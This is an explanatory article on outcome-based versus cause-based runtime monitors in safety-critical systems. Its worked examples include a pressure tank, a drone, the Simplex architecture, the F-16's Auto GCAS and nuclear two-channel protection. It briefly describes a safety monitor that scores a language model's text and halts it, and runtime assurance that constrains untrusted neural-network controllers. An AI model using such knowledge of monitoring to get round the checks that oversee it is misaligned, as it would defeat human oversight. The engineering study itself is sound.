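# Outcome-based and cause-based runtime monitors in safety-critical automated systems

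## What runtime monitors do and the two ways of triggering them

A runtime monitor is a device or program that watches a system in operation and raises an alarm or starts a response when something goes wrong. Examples include the pressure cut-out on a boiler and the ground proximity warning in an airliner's cockpit. Engineers test a system before it enters service, but tests cover only the conditions someone thought to try, so a monitor watches for problems that arise in service.

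Designers have two broad ways of deciding when a monitor should act. An outcome-based monitor triggers when the system leaves, or is predicted to leave, the range of states its designers judge safe, whatever the cause. A cause-based monitor triggers when it infers a specific fault, such as a jammed valve or a failed sensor.

### Measurement, trigger and response

A monitor of either kind has three parts: something it measures, a trigger (the condition that makes it act) and a response. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple monitor for a large language model, a program that generates text piece by piece. A second model scores the text for safety as it appears, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold. The alarm can halt the text or call in a stronger checker or a human reviewer.

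*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other machines that act in the physical world, has the designer specify more than this for each monitored condition, including how often the signal updates, the deadline for the response and who has the authority to confirm or resolve the event. The deadline is easy to forget, but even with an accurate measurement and a well-placed threshold, the response can come too late to help.

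In an invented example, a closed tank of liquid sits on an electric heater. A controller reads a temperature sensor and adjusts the heater, while a relief valve releases vapour to hold the pressure near 6 bar. The designers judge the tank safe up to 10 bar, and it bursts at 14 bar. Any of three faults can raise the pressure. The relief valve may stick shut. The heater's switch may weld closed, so the heater keeps running and makes more vapour than the valve can release. Or the temperature sensor may drift and read too low, so the controller keeps heating liquid that is already hot enough. The pressure gauge reading rises in all three cases.

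### From fault to harm

A fault is the defect or event that starts a chain of effects, here the valve sticking. A failure is the loss of a function the system was meant to perform. Here, the tank can no longer release vapour. Engineers distinguish the two because a fault need not lead to a failure. If the tank had a second relief valve, the first could stick for months and the tank would still work.

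A fault usually has a measurable effect before it becomes dangerous, such as a lack of flow in a vent line or a slow rise in pressure. This effect is called a precursor. The safe envelope is the set of states judged safe. For this tank, that means every pressure up to 10 bar, though a real plant would also limit temperature and liquid level. Suppose the valve sticks while the heater is on, and the pressure then rises by half a bar a minute.

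| Minute | Pressure | What happens | What can trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 bar | The valve sticks shut (fault) | Nothing yet |
| 1 | 6.5 bar | The vent line shows no flow although the valve should be open (precursor) | A cause-based monitor for the valve |
| 5 | 8.5 bar | At the present rate, 10 bar is three minutes away | An outcome-based monitor that predicts three minutes ahead |
| 8 | 10 bar | The tank leaves the safe envelope | An outcome-based monitor without prediction |
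| 14 | 13 bar | Last chance to cut the heater, since stored heat will add almost another bar | Any later trigger comes too late |
| 16 | 14 bar | The tank bursts (harm) | |

*Fault Management Metrics*, by Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues, describes the situation as a race between the effects of the failure and the response to it. Fault management is the engineering of systems that detect their own failures and respond to them, and the paper times detection, diagnosis, decision and response as one sequence. Diagnosis time therefore affects which monitor in the table triggers first. The cause-based monitor does so only because a single flow reading identifies the valve as the cause. If it needed six more minutes of readings to rule out the heater and the sensor, it would trigger at minute 7, after the monitor that predicts.

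### Telling the two kinds apart

Most triggers can be classified as outcome-based or cause-based by asking whether they would fire in the same way whatever had produced the state. A switch set to 10 bar is outcome-based, because it fires for the stuck valve, the welded heater switch, the drifting temperature sensor and any unforeseen fault that raises the pressure to that level. The flow trigger is cause-based. It does not fire when the heater runs on, because vapour is still flowing through the vent line, even though the pressure is rising towards 10 bar.

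Cause-based monitors often work from a residual, which is the difference between a measured value and the value predicted by a model of the healthy system. If the model predicts a pressure of 6 bar, given the heater's power and an open valve, and the gauge reads 8, the residual is 2 bar. A single residual shows that something is wrong, but the monitor needs a pattern to identify the fault, such as a pressure residual together with a missing flow and a normal heater current.

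Johnson and colleagues give a satellite example of a trigger that passes the test. A detector flags a failure when the craft turns too slowly during a manoeuvre. The cause may be a thruster valve stuck closed, debris blocking a propellant line, or an isolation valve that has shut, and behind each of these there may be a power loss or a stray command. The same detector catches the failure in every case. Johnson and colleagues report a similar narrowing on a much larger scale for NASA's Space Launch System, a heavy rocket, which has over 16,000 failure modes (the distinct ways in which parts can fail) but only about 1,300 failure scenarios that can lose the mission.

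The distinction is nonetheless one of degree, and it blurs in several places.

Prediction is the first of them. *Generalized Philosophy of Alerting with Applications for Parallel Approach Collision Prevention* (Winder and Kuchar, 2000) compares three ways of warning of a collision between aircraft that are landing side by side. The first raises an alert when an aircraft enters a strip of forbidden airspace between the two approach paths. The second projects the flight paths forward and raises an alert if the aircraft would come too close together. The third estimates the chance that an escape turn begun now would end in a collision, and raises an alert when that chance reaches 0.001. None of them depends on why an aircraft strayed, so all three pass the test, but they act at different points along the chain. Predictions also rest on assumptions. Extrapolating the tank's pressure at half a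 bar a minute assumes that the heating will stay as it is, which is a small claim about the cause.

Triggers based on precursors make the distinction between outcome-based and cause-based monitors even less clear. *Application of Fault Management Theory* assesses candidate abort triggers for the Space Launch System, which was still being designed. One candidate is abnormal pressure in a solid booster. This trigger would fire regardless of what had disturbed the pressure, but it would warn of one specific impending event, the booster's rupture. A tank alarm set at 7 bar is similar. It uses the same gauge as the outcome-based monitor and also fires regardless of cause, but nothing dangerous has happened at 7 bar. Designers call the gap between such a threshold and the hazard a safety margin, and *SMOF*, a framework for generating the rules that robot monitors follow, starts from that concept.

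A trigger counts as outcome-based or cause-based only relative to a stated system and a stated harm. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a guide for engineers who keep large computer services running, separates symptoms from causes but adds that "one person's symptom is another person's cause". For example, slow database reads are a symptom to the engineer in charge of the database and a cause to the colleague whose website has slowed down. On the tank, "no vapour is leaving" is likewise an outcome for whoever maintains the valve and a cause for whoever is responsible for the vessel. Arguments over the two designs go wrong when each side assumes a different system boundary.

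### False alarms, missed detections and warning time

A false alarm is a trigger when no response was needed. In process plants, where the response is often a shutdown, engineers also call it a spurious trip. A missed detection is the absence of a trigger when a response was needed. Lo and colleagues express false alarms per mission and missed detections per failure. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a monitor can raise a false alarm on any flight but can only miss a failure that has occurred.

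False alarms are hard to count because, as Winder and Kuchar point out, the alert removes the chance to see what the system would have done without it. If an operator cuts the heater at 10 bar, nobody learns whether the pressure would have levelled off at 11. Simulation can avoid this problem. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the complete state of simulated robot arms at regular points during their tasks, then restored each state and let the run continue with and without a recovery manoeuvre. They needed 128,340 such continuations for two robot-control models. Engineers at a chemical plant cannot restore an earlier state, so they have to judge from records and models which trips were spurious.

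Warning time is the time between the trigger and the moment when a response can no longer prevent harm. For the stuck valve, that moment comes at minute 14, so the flow trigger gives 13 minutes of warning, the predictive trigger gives 9 and the 10-bar switch gives 6. Schirmer and colleagues define detection delay as the share of the text that the monitor has processed before a correct alarm. This delay is measured from the start of the text rather than back from the point of no return, so a monitor can have a short delay and still leave no time to act.

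Warning time also depends on the response. If nobody can cut the heater remotely and a worker has to walk over and open a drain, which takes seven minutes, the last useful moment moves from minute 14 to minute 9, and the switch at 10 bar gives only one minute of warning. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured this effect by finding the last saved point in each failed run at which the robot still had at least an even chance of finishing its task. In one set of 66 failures, 14 had such a point when the robot could only carry on as before, and 34 did when it could also use the scripted recovery manoeuvre. The manoeuvre did not always help, and in other test conditions it lowered the chance of success.

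### The share of alarms that are real

Operators care about a number that neither error rate gives them: when an alarm sounds, how likely is it that something is wrong? Let *p* be the frequency of the hazard, that is, the share of cases in which a response is needed. Let *d* be the detection rate, the share of those cases in which the monitor triggers, and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of the remaining cases in which it triggers anyway. Then

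**share of alarms that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)**

The numerator counts the real alarms and the denominator counts all alarms. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2015) gives the example of an imaginary air cargo scanner. Of 10,100 items, 100 contain explosives, so *p* is about 0.01. The scanner flags 90 of those 100 (*d* = 0.90) and 500 of the 10,000 harmless items (*f* = 0.05). Of the 590 alarms, 90 are real, a share of 0.15. The scanner is good by the usual laboratory measures, but about five out of six alarms its operator checks will be false.

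This happens because *p* is small. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* makes the same point about cars, where collisions are so rare that most warnings will be false even if the system is sensitive and has a low false-alarm rate. A tank that runs continuously has no separate cases, so the analyst has to choose a unit, such as a day of operation. If pressure rose dangerously on one day in a thousand and the monitor had the scanner's error rates, fewer than 2 alarms in 100 would be real.

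How much this matters depends on the consequences of a needless response. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated them for robots that stop and start over when the monitor triggers. Even if a detector recognised every failing run at its first moment, the wasted restarts would outweigh the time saved once it raised false alarms on more than 2.0 to 3.3 per cent of successful runs. This limit rises as failures become more common. It comes from a model that counts time and resets but not injuries.

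The formula applies to both kinds of monitor, but *p* differs. For the switch at 10 bar, *p* is the frequency of dangerous pressure from any source. For the flow trigger, it is the frequency of dangerous pressure from a stuck valve alone. This frequency is lower, so the flow trigger needs a lower false alarm rate for its alarms to be equally trustworthy.

### The question in dispute

Engineers hold three positions on which trigger should have the authority to act when a needless intervention or a missed one can be costly or fatal. Designers of nuclear plant emergency procedures and launch abort systems have faced this choice, and developers of robots and language models now face it too.

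The first way is to trigger on the outcome. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) describes the Simplex architecture, a well-known form of this, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over from a high-performance one when the system reaches the edge of an envelope fixed at design time. Runtime assurance is the general name for architectures in which a trusted monitor and backup limit what an untrusted controller can do.

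The second way is to trigger on the cause, so that the response can fit the fault. *Safe AI* (2022) describes the usual sequence of fault detection, isolation and recovery, in which a monitor reports that the system has violated a required property, and a command module then isolates the cause and attempts a recovery.

The third is to layer both. Even Ewaschuk, in *My Philosophy on Alerting*, written from his experience of running Google's services, calls cause-based alerts "bad (but sometimes necessary)". If any one trigger can start the response, the layers together detect more, but their false alarms accumulate. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) reports this pattern for a camera-based landing system, where the combined safety gain was nearly the sum of the individual monitors' gains, but the system was available less often. If a second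 monitor has to confirm the first, there are fewer false alarms, but some real detections are lost too. When Cazares adds a second, better scanner that examines only what the first has flagged, the share of alarms that are real rises from 0.15 to 0.78, while the detection rate falls from 0.90 to 0.88.

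## The case for triggering on the outcome

Engineers who favour outcome-based monitors usually argue first that a complex system can go wrong in more ways than anyone can list, but that these lead to far fewer dangerous states, as on the Space Launch System. Fighter aircraft are a more extreme case. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a manufacturer's account of a safety system on the F-16, gives several reasons why a pilot might fly an undamaged jet into the ground. Hard manoeuvres can disorient pilots or knock them unconscious, and a pilot in combat can have too much to do or stare too long at a target. A monitor built to detect unconsciousness would miss the disoriented pilot, but one that detects an approaching collision with the ground covers both, along with causes nobody has thought of.

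They also point out that some responses need no diagnosis, which would only use up warning time. An aircraft about to hit the ground has to climb, whatever brought it there. On the tank from the previous section, cutting power to the heater stops the pressure from rising further under all three faults, provided the cut-off does not run through the switch that has welded shut.

Finally, supporters argue that an outcome-based monitor is easier to verify than the main controller. Designers of commercial aircraft have to show that the worst failures are "extremely improbable", which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives as a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. A single aircraft would need more than 110,000 years to fly a billion hours, so testing alone cannot show this. Mathematical analysis sometimes can for simple software, but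 rarely for a large program or a neural network. A monitor that compares a distance with a threshold is small enough to analyse completely. Hobbs and colleagues note that this analysis gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design built on this reasoning is Simplex, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed in the 1990s. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*, presented it as a way to change control software safely while the system is running. Lui Sha, a co-author, generalised the idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes the aim as combining two algorithms so that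 the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

In Simplex, an untrusted controller runs the system in normal use. It may be new software, a neural network or a person, and the safety argument does not depend on its being right. Simplex also has a trusted backup controller, which may be slow or crude but is simple enough for engineers to verify. In a car, the backup might only brake to a halt.

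The designers then work out the recoverable set, which contains the states from which the backup could take over and keep the system within its safety limits from then on. It is smaller than the set of states in which nothing bad has happened yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything, but its brakes can no longer prevent the crash.

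Finally, the monitor needs a switching rule. At each check, it computes where the system could be by the next check if the untrusted controller issues the worst command it can. If any of those states lies outside the recoverable set, the backup takes over immediately. Otherwise, the untrusted controller stays in control.

The system starts inside the recoverable set. At each check, the monitor leaves the untrusted controller in charge only if the system will still be inside the set at the next check. Otherwise, the backup takes over while recovery is still possible. The system is therefore guaranteed never to reach a state from which the backup cannot recover it, however badly the untrusted controller behaves.

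In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA checked this reasoning with a theorem prover, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated rules. They reduced the safety of the whole system to three conditions. First, the system must start in a safe state. Second, while the untrusted controller is in charge, the system must stay safe between checks and be recoverable whenever the monitor triggers a switch to the backup. Third, after any such switch, the backup must keep the system safe for as long as it is in control. The proof assumes nothing about the untrusted controller except physical limits such as top speed.

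A designer also has to decide when to hand control back. If the untrusted controller returns the moment the system is safe again, it may drive the system straight back to the edge of the safe region, and the two controllers can alternate rapidly. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and warn that it can wear out moving parts. One remedy is to keep the backup in control until the system meets a stricter release condition.

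### A drone and a wall

In an invented example of the switching rule, a drone flies towards a wall at a constant 10 m/s. The backup can brake at 5 m/s², but the brakes take 0.2 seconds to act after the monitor triggers. During that delay the drone covers 10 × 0.2 = 2 m. Braking from a speed *v* at a rate *a* takes a distance of *v*²/(2*a*), which here is 100/10 = 10 m. The drone therefore needs 12 m to stop.

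A threshold of 12 m would still be too late, because the monitor checks the distance only every 0.1 seconds and the drone covers 1 m between checks. Suppose a check finds the drone at 12.5 m. It can still stop, so a monitor with a 12 m threshold would let it continue, but the next check would find it at 11.5 m and it would hit the wall. The monitor has to switch at 13 m. With *τ* for the time between checks and *δ* for the delay,

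**switching distance = *vτ* + *vδ* + *v*²/2*a***

The threshold moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Switching distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 13 m |
| Checks every 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 17 m |
| Speed of 20 m/s instead of 10 m/s | 46 m |
| Braking at 4 m/s² instead of 5 m/s² | 15.5 m |
| The controller may accelerate at 5 m/s² until the brakes act | 16.5 m |

The last row is closer to what Simplex requires. A constant speed is an assumption about the untrusted controller, and if nobody can guarantee it, the monitor has to allow for the fastest approach the motors permit. Slagel and colleagues built the checking interval into their switching conditions in the same way. In one of their examples, a drone follows another at a safe distance. The proof succeeded only when they required the interval between checks to be no longer than the time the follower needs to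 brake from its highest speed to its lowest. They discovered this requirement while attempting the proof.

### The control-barrier condition

Simplex replaces one controller with another all at once. A gentler method adjusts the controller's commands continuously, and its central formula is the control-barrier condition. It starts from a quantity *h* that is positive inside the recoverable set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For the drone, at a distance *d* from the wall and with brakes that act at once, a suitable choice is the distance left over after stopping:

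***h* = *d* − *v*²/2*a***

To stay in the set, the system must not cross the edge. A result known as Nagumo's theorem makes this precise for systems that change smoothly: the set is safe if *h* is not falling at any point where *h* = 0. The control-barrier condition adds a limit inside the set as well, so that the system slows its approach before it gets to the edge:

**d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh***

Here *γ* is a positive constant that the designer chooses. *h* may fall quickly when it is large, but the permitted rate shrinks as *h* does and reaches zero at the edge. As long as *h* obeys this rule, it can decay towards zero but cannot pass below it.

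If *u* is the drone's acceleration towards the wall, the condition is *u* ≤ *a*(*γh*/*v* − 1). With *γ* = 1 per second and a speed of 10 m/s, the drone may accelerate at up to 5 m/s² when it is 30 m from the wall. At 20 m it may hold its speed but not increase it. At 15 m it has to brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder, and at 10 m it has to brake at the full 5 m/s². At each moment, a filter passes on the permitted command closest to the one the controller requested. The filter intervenes earlier than the switch but more smoothly, which matters if the vehicle carries passengers.

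Neither method refers to a fault. The quantity *h* is calculated from distance, speed and braking power, and it has the same value whether the controller has a software bug, a bad map or a careless operator.

### What the aviation standard requires

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21), published by the standards body ASTM in 2021, sets out what a developer has to build and show. It was written for drones, with the expectation that it would also apply to parts of crewed aircraft. It offers runtime assurance as an alternative to the usual evidence about how developers wrote and tested a function, for cases where that evidence is missing or impossible to produce, such as machine learning and components bought from the car industry.

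The architecture surrounds the untrusted function with four trusted parts. An input manager checks the incoming data. A safety monitor evaluates the aircraft, the function or both. A switch selects which function's commands go through, and one or more recovery functions serve as the backup. A safety assessment determines how rigorous the evidence for these four parts must be.

ASTM distinguishes the limits that keep the aircraft safe from the thresholds at which the monitor acts. In the drone example, the wall is the limit and 13 m is the threshold. If the aircraft crosses a limit, the whole runtime-assurance system has failed, even if the monitor triggered.

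The monitor and the recovery function also have to cover the same operating points. *ASTM F3269*, a paper Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues wrote while they and others were revising the standard, explains that the designer must check every operating point of the untrusted function, such as each combination of speed and control authority. At each point, a monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour and a recovery function must be able to keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the designer has to add one or forbid the aircraft to operate there.

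*Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a NASA report that compares its own recommendations with the standard, cites several further requirements for the moment of switching. The recovery function's output must be available as soon as the monitor selects it, exactly one function may command the aircraft at any time, and the designer must deal with the jolts and delays that a change of controller can cause.

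In the standard's introduction, ASTM writes that the monitor disengages the untrusted function when that function "is not operating correctly, or is driving the system to an unsafe state". Only the second condition describes an outcome. Nagarajan and colleagues likewise describe two variants of the architecture, one in which the monitor watches the aircraft's behaviour and one in which it watches the function directly. A monitor that watches the function is cause-based by the test in the previous section. It might disconnect an autopilot whose commands had become erratic while the aircraft was still flying level, but it would do nothing about a gust that pushed the aircraft off course. The standard therefore supports runtime assurance in general but does not settle which trigger to use.

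Brat and Pai recommend that developers meet all their usual obligations to verify the main function even when a monitor is present, because the monitor and the function may interact in hazardous ways. They see runtime assurance as an extra layer of defence. This weakens the economic argument for Simplex, since developers must still do the work that Simplex was meant to spare them.

### Flight envelope protection and ground collision avoidance

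Airlines have used one kind of outcome-based limit, flight envelope protection, for decades. In a fly-by-wire airliner, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The computers can hold the aircraft within limits on its speed, bank and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air, which causes a stall if it grows too large). On an Airbus in its normal mode, a pilot who pulls the stick all the way back gets the largest angle of attack the computers allow, and the aircraft does not stall. The limit is the same whether the pilot is startled, mistaken or dodging another aircraft, but it depends on sensors that can be wrong.

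The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, applies the same principle to collisions with the ground. The pilot is the untrusted controller, and the backup is a manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls up. The recoverable set is hard to calculate in advance because it depends on the terrain as well as the aircraft's speed, height and attitude, so the system repeatedly simulates this manoeuvre during flight.

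Hook and Skoog describe the steps in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*. The system senses the aircraft's motion and the surrounding air, and predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began the escape manoeuvre. It scans the terrain and reduces it to a simplified profile. It then compares the path with the profile, allowing for uncertainty in each, to find how close the aircraft would come to the ground and how much time is left to escape. When that time runs out, the system rechecks its data and commands the manoeuvre.

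Hobbs and colleagues explain why such a simulation can support a guarantee that lasts longer than the simulation. The predicted path has to stay within the safety limits and end in a state known to be safe indefinitely, such as standing still for a car or circling at a safe height for an aeroplane. However, small errors in the model grow as the prediction reaches further ahead.

Auto GCAS triggers as late as it can. Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force that operates its fighters, requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Fighter pilots fly low and dive at targets on purpose, and a cautious threshold would interrupt them during an attack. The trade site Defence Blog reports that pilots can also override the system, and if it annoyed them enough to do so, it would no longer protect them. However, a late trigger leaves little room for error in the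 predicted path.

Hobbs and colleagues recount an incident over Arizona in May 2016 that shows how late an outcome-based monitor can intervene. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the average rate of that dive, the aircraft would have fallen 3,000 feet in little more than three seconds.

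Research on the system ran from the mid-1980s to 2011, according to Hook and Skoog. Test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base proved it in flight before it entered service. The US Air Force installed it on its F-16s from 2014 and on the F-35 from 2019. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in late 2014, when installation had just begun, two F-16 pilots died after becoming disoriented and flying into the sea or the ground. The magazine credits the system with saving two other pilots within its first four months.

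The total has grown since. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved, and Lockheed Martin lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Before the system entered service, its developers expected it to save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the remaining life of the US F-16 fleet, according to the trade site DefenceTalk. Both counts of pilots saved already exceed the 10 expected, but the comparison is loose because the saves include at least one trainee from an allied country. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes that trainee's visit to the test squadron.

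These counts come from the organisations that built or bought the system, and they record only its successes. A full assessment would also need the numbers of unnecessary activations and of crashes the system failed to prevent. The laboratory's claim that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of collisions of this kind is an estimate of what the design can do, and a dozen saves cannot confirm it. Still, the saves are unusually convincing, because when a pilot is unconscious in a steep dive, there is little doubt that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed.

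### How much a simple monitor adds

Multiplying the failure probabilities of a complex system and its backup usually underestimates how often both will fail, because systems built by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult cases. If each fails on one demand in a thousand, the pair will usually fail together on more than one in a million. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, identified a special case in which multiplication is valid.

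Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England. Two protection systems, or channels, monitor the reactor, and either can shut it down. The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much code was free of faults, so the requirement was that the channel fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler, and its designers might reasonably claim that it has no design faults.

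Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect", where perfect means that it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it operates. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and *p*<sub>B</sub> the probability that the simple channel B is not perfect.

1. The pair fails only if both channels fail. A perfect B never fails, so the pair can fail only if A fails on this demand and B is imperfect.
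2. Nobody knows how often an imperfect B would fail, so the argument assumes the worst, namely that it fails every time A does.
3. Whether B is perfect is a fixed fact about its design. Learning that fact does not change the chance that A fails on this particular demand, so the two probabilities multiply.

The result is an upper limit:

**probability that the pair fails on a demand ≤ *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>**

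The third step would not work for two ordinary channels, because a demand on which A fails is probably a hard one, which makes B more likely to fail too. Whether B is perfect does not change from one demand to the next, so this link disappears. If *p*<sub>A</sub> is 1 in 1,000 and the chance that B has a flaw is 1 in 100, the chance that the pair fails on a demand is at most 1 in 100,000.

The multiplication is exact only if the assessor knows both probabilities. In practice assessors are uncertain about them, and their beliefs about one channel can depend on what they learn about the other. An assessor who sees A fail in a test may wonder whether the people who wrote the requirements misunderstood the reactor, in which case B would be wrong too. To allow for this, Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C* for the probability of a fault common to both channels, which gives a limit of roughly *C*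 + *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>. They suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for *C*. In the example above this doubles the limit to two in 100,000, and improving either channel cannot bring it below one in 100,000.

The argument also requires that either channel can bring the system to a safe state on its own, which is possible for a reactor that can shut down but harder for an aircraft in flight. The channels must share almost no equipment. The calculation leaves out random hardware failures, which engineers understand better and can add separately. A mathematical proof that B meets its specification doesn't establish that B is perfect, because the specification may be wrong. If B fails even once in testing, the developers can no longer claim it is perfect and have to replace it. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2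 system*, later extended the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

The mathematics does not distinguish between outcome and cause triggers, but its definition of perfection favours outcome triggers. A perfect channel never misses a dangerous demand. The tank's flow trigger could always work as designed and still not be perfect, because it does not respond when the heater keeps running. A cause-based channel could be perfect only if its list of causes were complete, and defenders of outcome triggers doubt that such lists are. A pressure switch needs only a correct limit and a reliable reading.

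The limit covers only failures to act. Littlewood and Rushby analyse needless shutdowns separately, then combine the two kinds of failure for monitored aircraft systems.

### When the envelope is wrong

Critics reply that outcome triggers only replace one hard task with another. Designers no longer need a complete list of faults, but they do need a correct envelope, and they can draw it too tightly or in the wrong place.

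Tight envelopes are common because they are easier to prove safe. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that the usual methods of calculating a safe set in advance work poorly for complex systems and may find only a small part of the true set. In one of their examples, a weight on a damped spring must keep both its position and its velocity between −1 and 1. The safe region they calculate is an ellipse covering about 69 per cent of the allowed states, and they note that a larger safe region exists. A monitor based on the ellipse would therefore intervene in some harmless states. Simulating the backup's path during operation, as Auto GCAS does, recovers some of the safe states that the advance calculation excludes.

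Too much caution makes the drone brake earlier than it needs to. A designer who is unsure of the brakes might assume that they manage only 2.5 m/s², which raises the switching distance from 13 m to 23 m. The drone then brakes 10 m too early on every fast approach, and an owner who uses it to inspect walls will want the monitor removed.

An envelope in the wrong place is more dangerous, since the monitor can work as designed and still fail to prevent the accident. If the designer assumes braking of 5 m/s² but a damaged motor reduces it to 4 m/s², the drone switches at 13 m as intended, covers 2 m during the delay and hits the wall at about 3.5 m/s. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha raise this problem for Simplex itself in *RSimplex*. They argue that the original architecture deals well with faulty software, but that a physical failure can change how the system moves, so the backup and its recoverable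 set may no longer suit it. They designed RSimplex to handle software and physical failures that occur together.

An envelope can also leave out a danger, because someone has to list the dangerous outcomes, even though there may be fewer of them than causes. If the tank holds a toxic liquid and springs a leak, the pressure falls, so a switch set to 10 bar will not trigger.

Defenders of outcome-based monitors have reasonable answers to most of these objections. Outside experts can review a dozen limits more easily than thousands of fault descriptions, and test pilots can measure braking distances and escape paths directly. Designers can also calculate a set of states that stays safe under every disturbance up to a stated size, although this tightens the envelope further. The damaged motor is harder to address. A margin wide enough for a drone with a failed motor would restrict an undamaged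 drone on every flight, and a narrower margin is correct only while the motors work. The monitor would need information about the fault to set the right threshold for both cases.

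## The case for triggering on the cause

A monitor that could detect the drone's damaged motor would lengthen the switching distance for that drone without changing it for undamaged ones. Engineers in fault diagnosis and health management, the fields concerned with finding faults in machines while they run, base their case for cause-based monitors on examples like this.

### What a monitor gains by knowing the fault

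The most obvious advantage of triggering on the cause is earlier warning. On the tank, the missing vent flow gave 13 minutes of warning, while the pressure switch set at 10 bar gave 6. The advantage can be larger when a plant's own controls mask the fault. If the tank develops a small vapour leak above the liquid, the relief valve closes slightly to hold the pressure, so the gauge stays at 6 bar while vapour escapes into the room. The pressure switch would never trigger, but the vent flow would be lower than the heater's power implies.

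A monitor that identifies the fault also allows a milder response. If it detects that the temperature sensor has drifted, the controller can switch to a spare sensor and the tank can keep running. A monitor that detects only excessive pressure has to cut the heater. The same choice arises in nuclear plants, where a shutdown is expensive and puts demands on the safety equipment. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, reviewed several years of reactor shutdowns to find ones that automation might have prevented. Its candidate measures include an automatic response to the loss of a feedwater pump and a rapid, controlled reduction in power when the turbine generator loses its load. Both depend on a trigger that identifies what has failed.

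The third argument is that cause-based monitors can detect the loss of a backup while the system still looks healthy. If the tank has two relief valves and one sticks shut, the pressure stays at 6 bar and no outcome-based monitor triggers. This is correct by the outcome-based criterion, since the tank is inside its safe envelope. But if the second valve also sticks, nothing will release the vapour. Only a monitor that checks the valves themselves can prompt someone to repair the first one before that happens.

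### From a prediction to an alarm

Model-based fault detection starts with a model of how the healthy system behaves, which engineers usually already have because they needed it to design the system. *Managing Space System Anomalies Using First Principles Reasoning* (Kitts, 2006) describes the method for satellites and their ground stations. The monitor feeds the system's real inputs into the model and compares the model's outputs with the measured ones. Assuming the model is accurate, it treats any disagreement as a symptom.

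For the tank, the model could make three predictions:

- The pressure should be 6 bar.
- The vent flow should match the vapour that the heater's current can produce, up to the most that the open valve can pass.
- The liquid's temperature should be the boiling point at the measured pressure.

Subtracting each prediction from its measurement gives three residuals. In a healthy tank, they fluctuate around zero because sensors are noisy and models are approximate.

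The noise makes small faults hard to detect. If the pressure residual normally wanders by 0.1 bar or so, a designer might set an alarm at 0.3 bar to avoid constant false alarms. A relief valve that has begun to stick and raises the pressure by 0.2 bar would then usually go unnoticed, however long it lasted. A cumulative-sum test catches such faults by adding up the evidence from successive readings. With *r*<sub>t</sub> for the residual at reading *t*, it keeps a running sum *S*<sub>t</sub> that starts at zero:

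***S*<sub>t</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>t−1</sub> + *r*<sub>t</sub> − *κ*)**

The monitor triggers when *S*<sub>t</sub> exceeds a threshold *H*. The test subtracts a fixed drift allowance *κ* at every reading so that ordinary noise and small model errors do not build up. Without the maximum with zero, a long healthy period could make *S*<sub>t</sub> strongly negative, and the monitor would then take longer to detect a later fault. In this invented run, *κ* is 0.1 bar, *H* is 0.5 bar, and the valve begins to stick just before the fifth reading.

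| Reading | Residual (bar) | Running sum (bar) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 4 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.58 (alarm) |

No single reading reaches 0.3 bar, so the simple alarm would have missed this fault. The cumulative sum detects it on the sixth reading after the fault begins.

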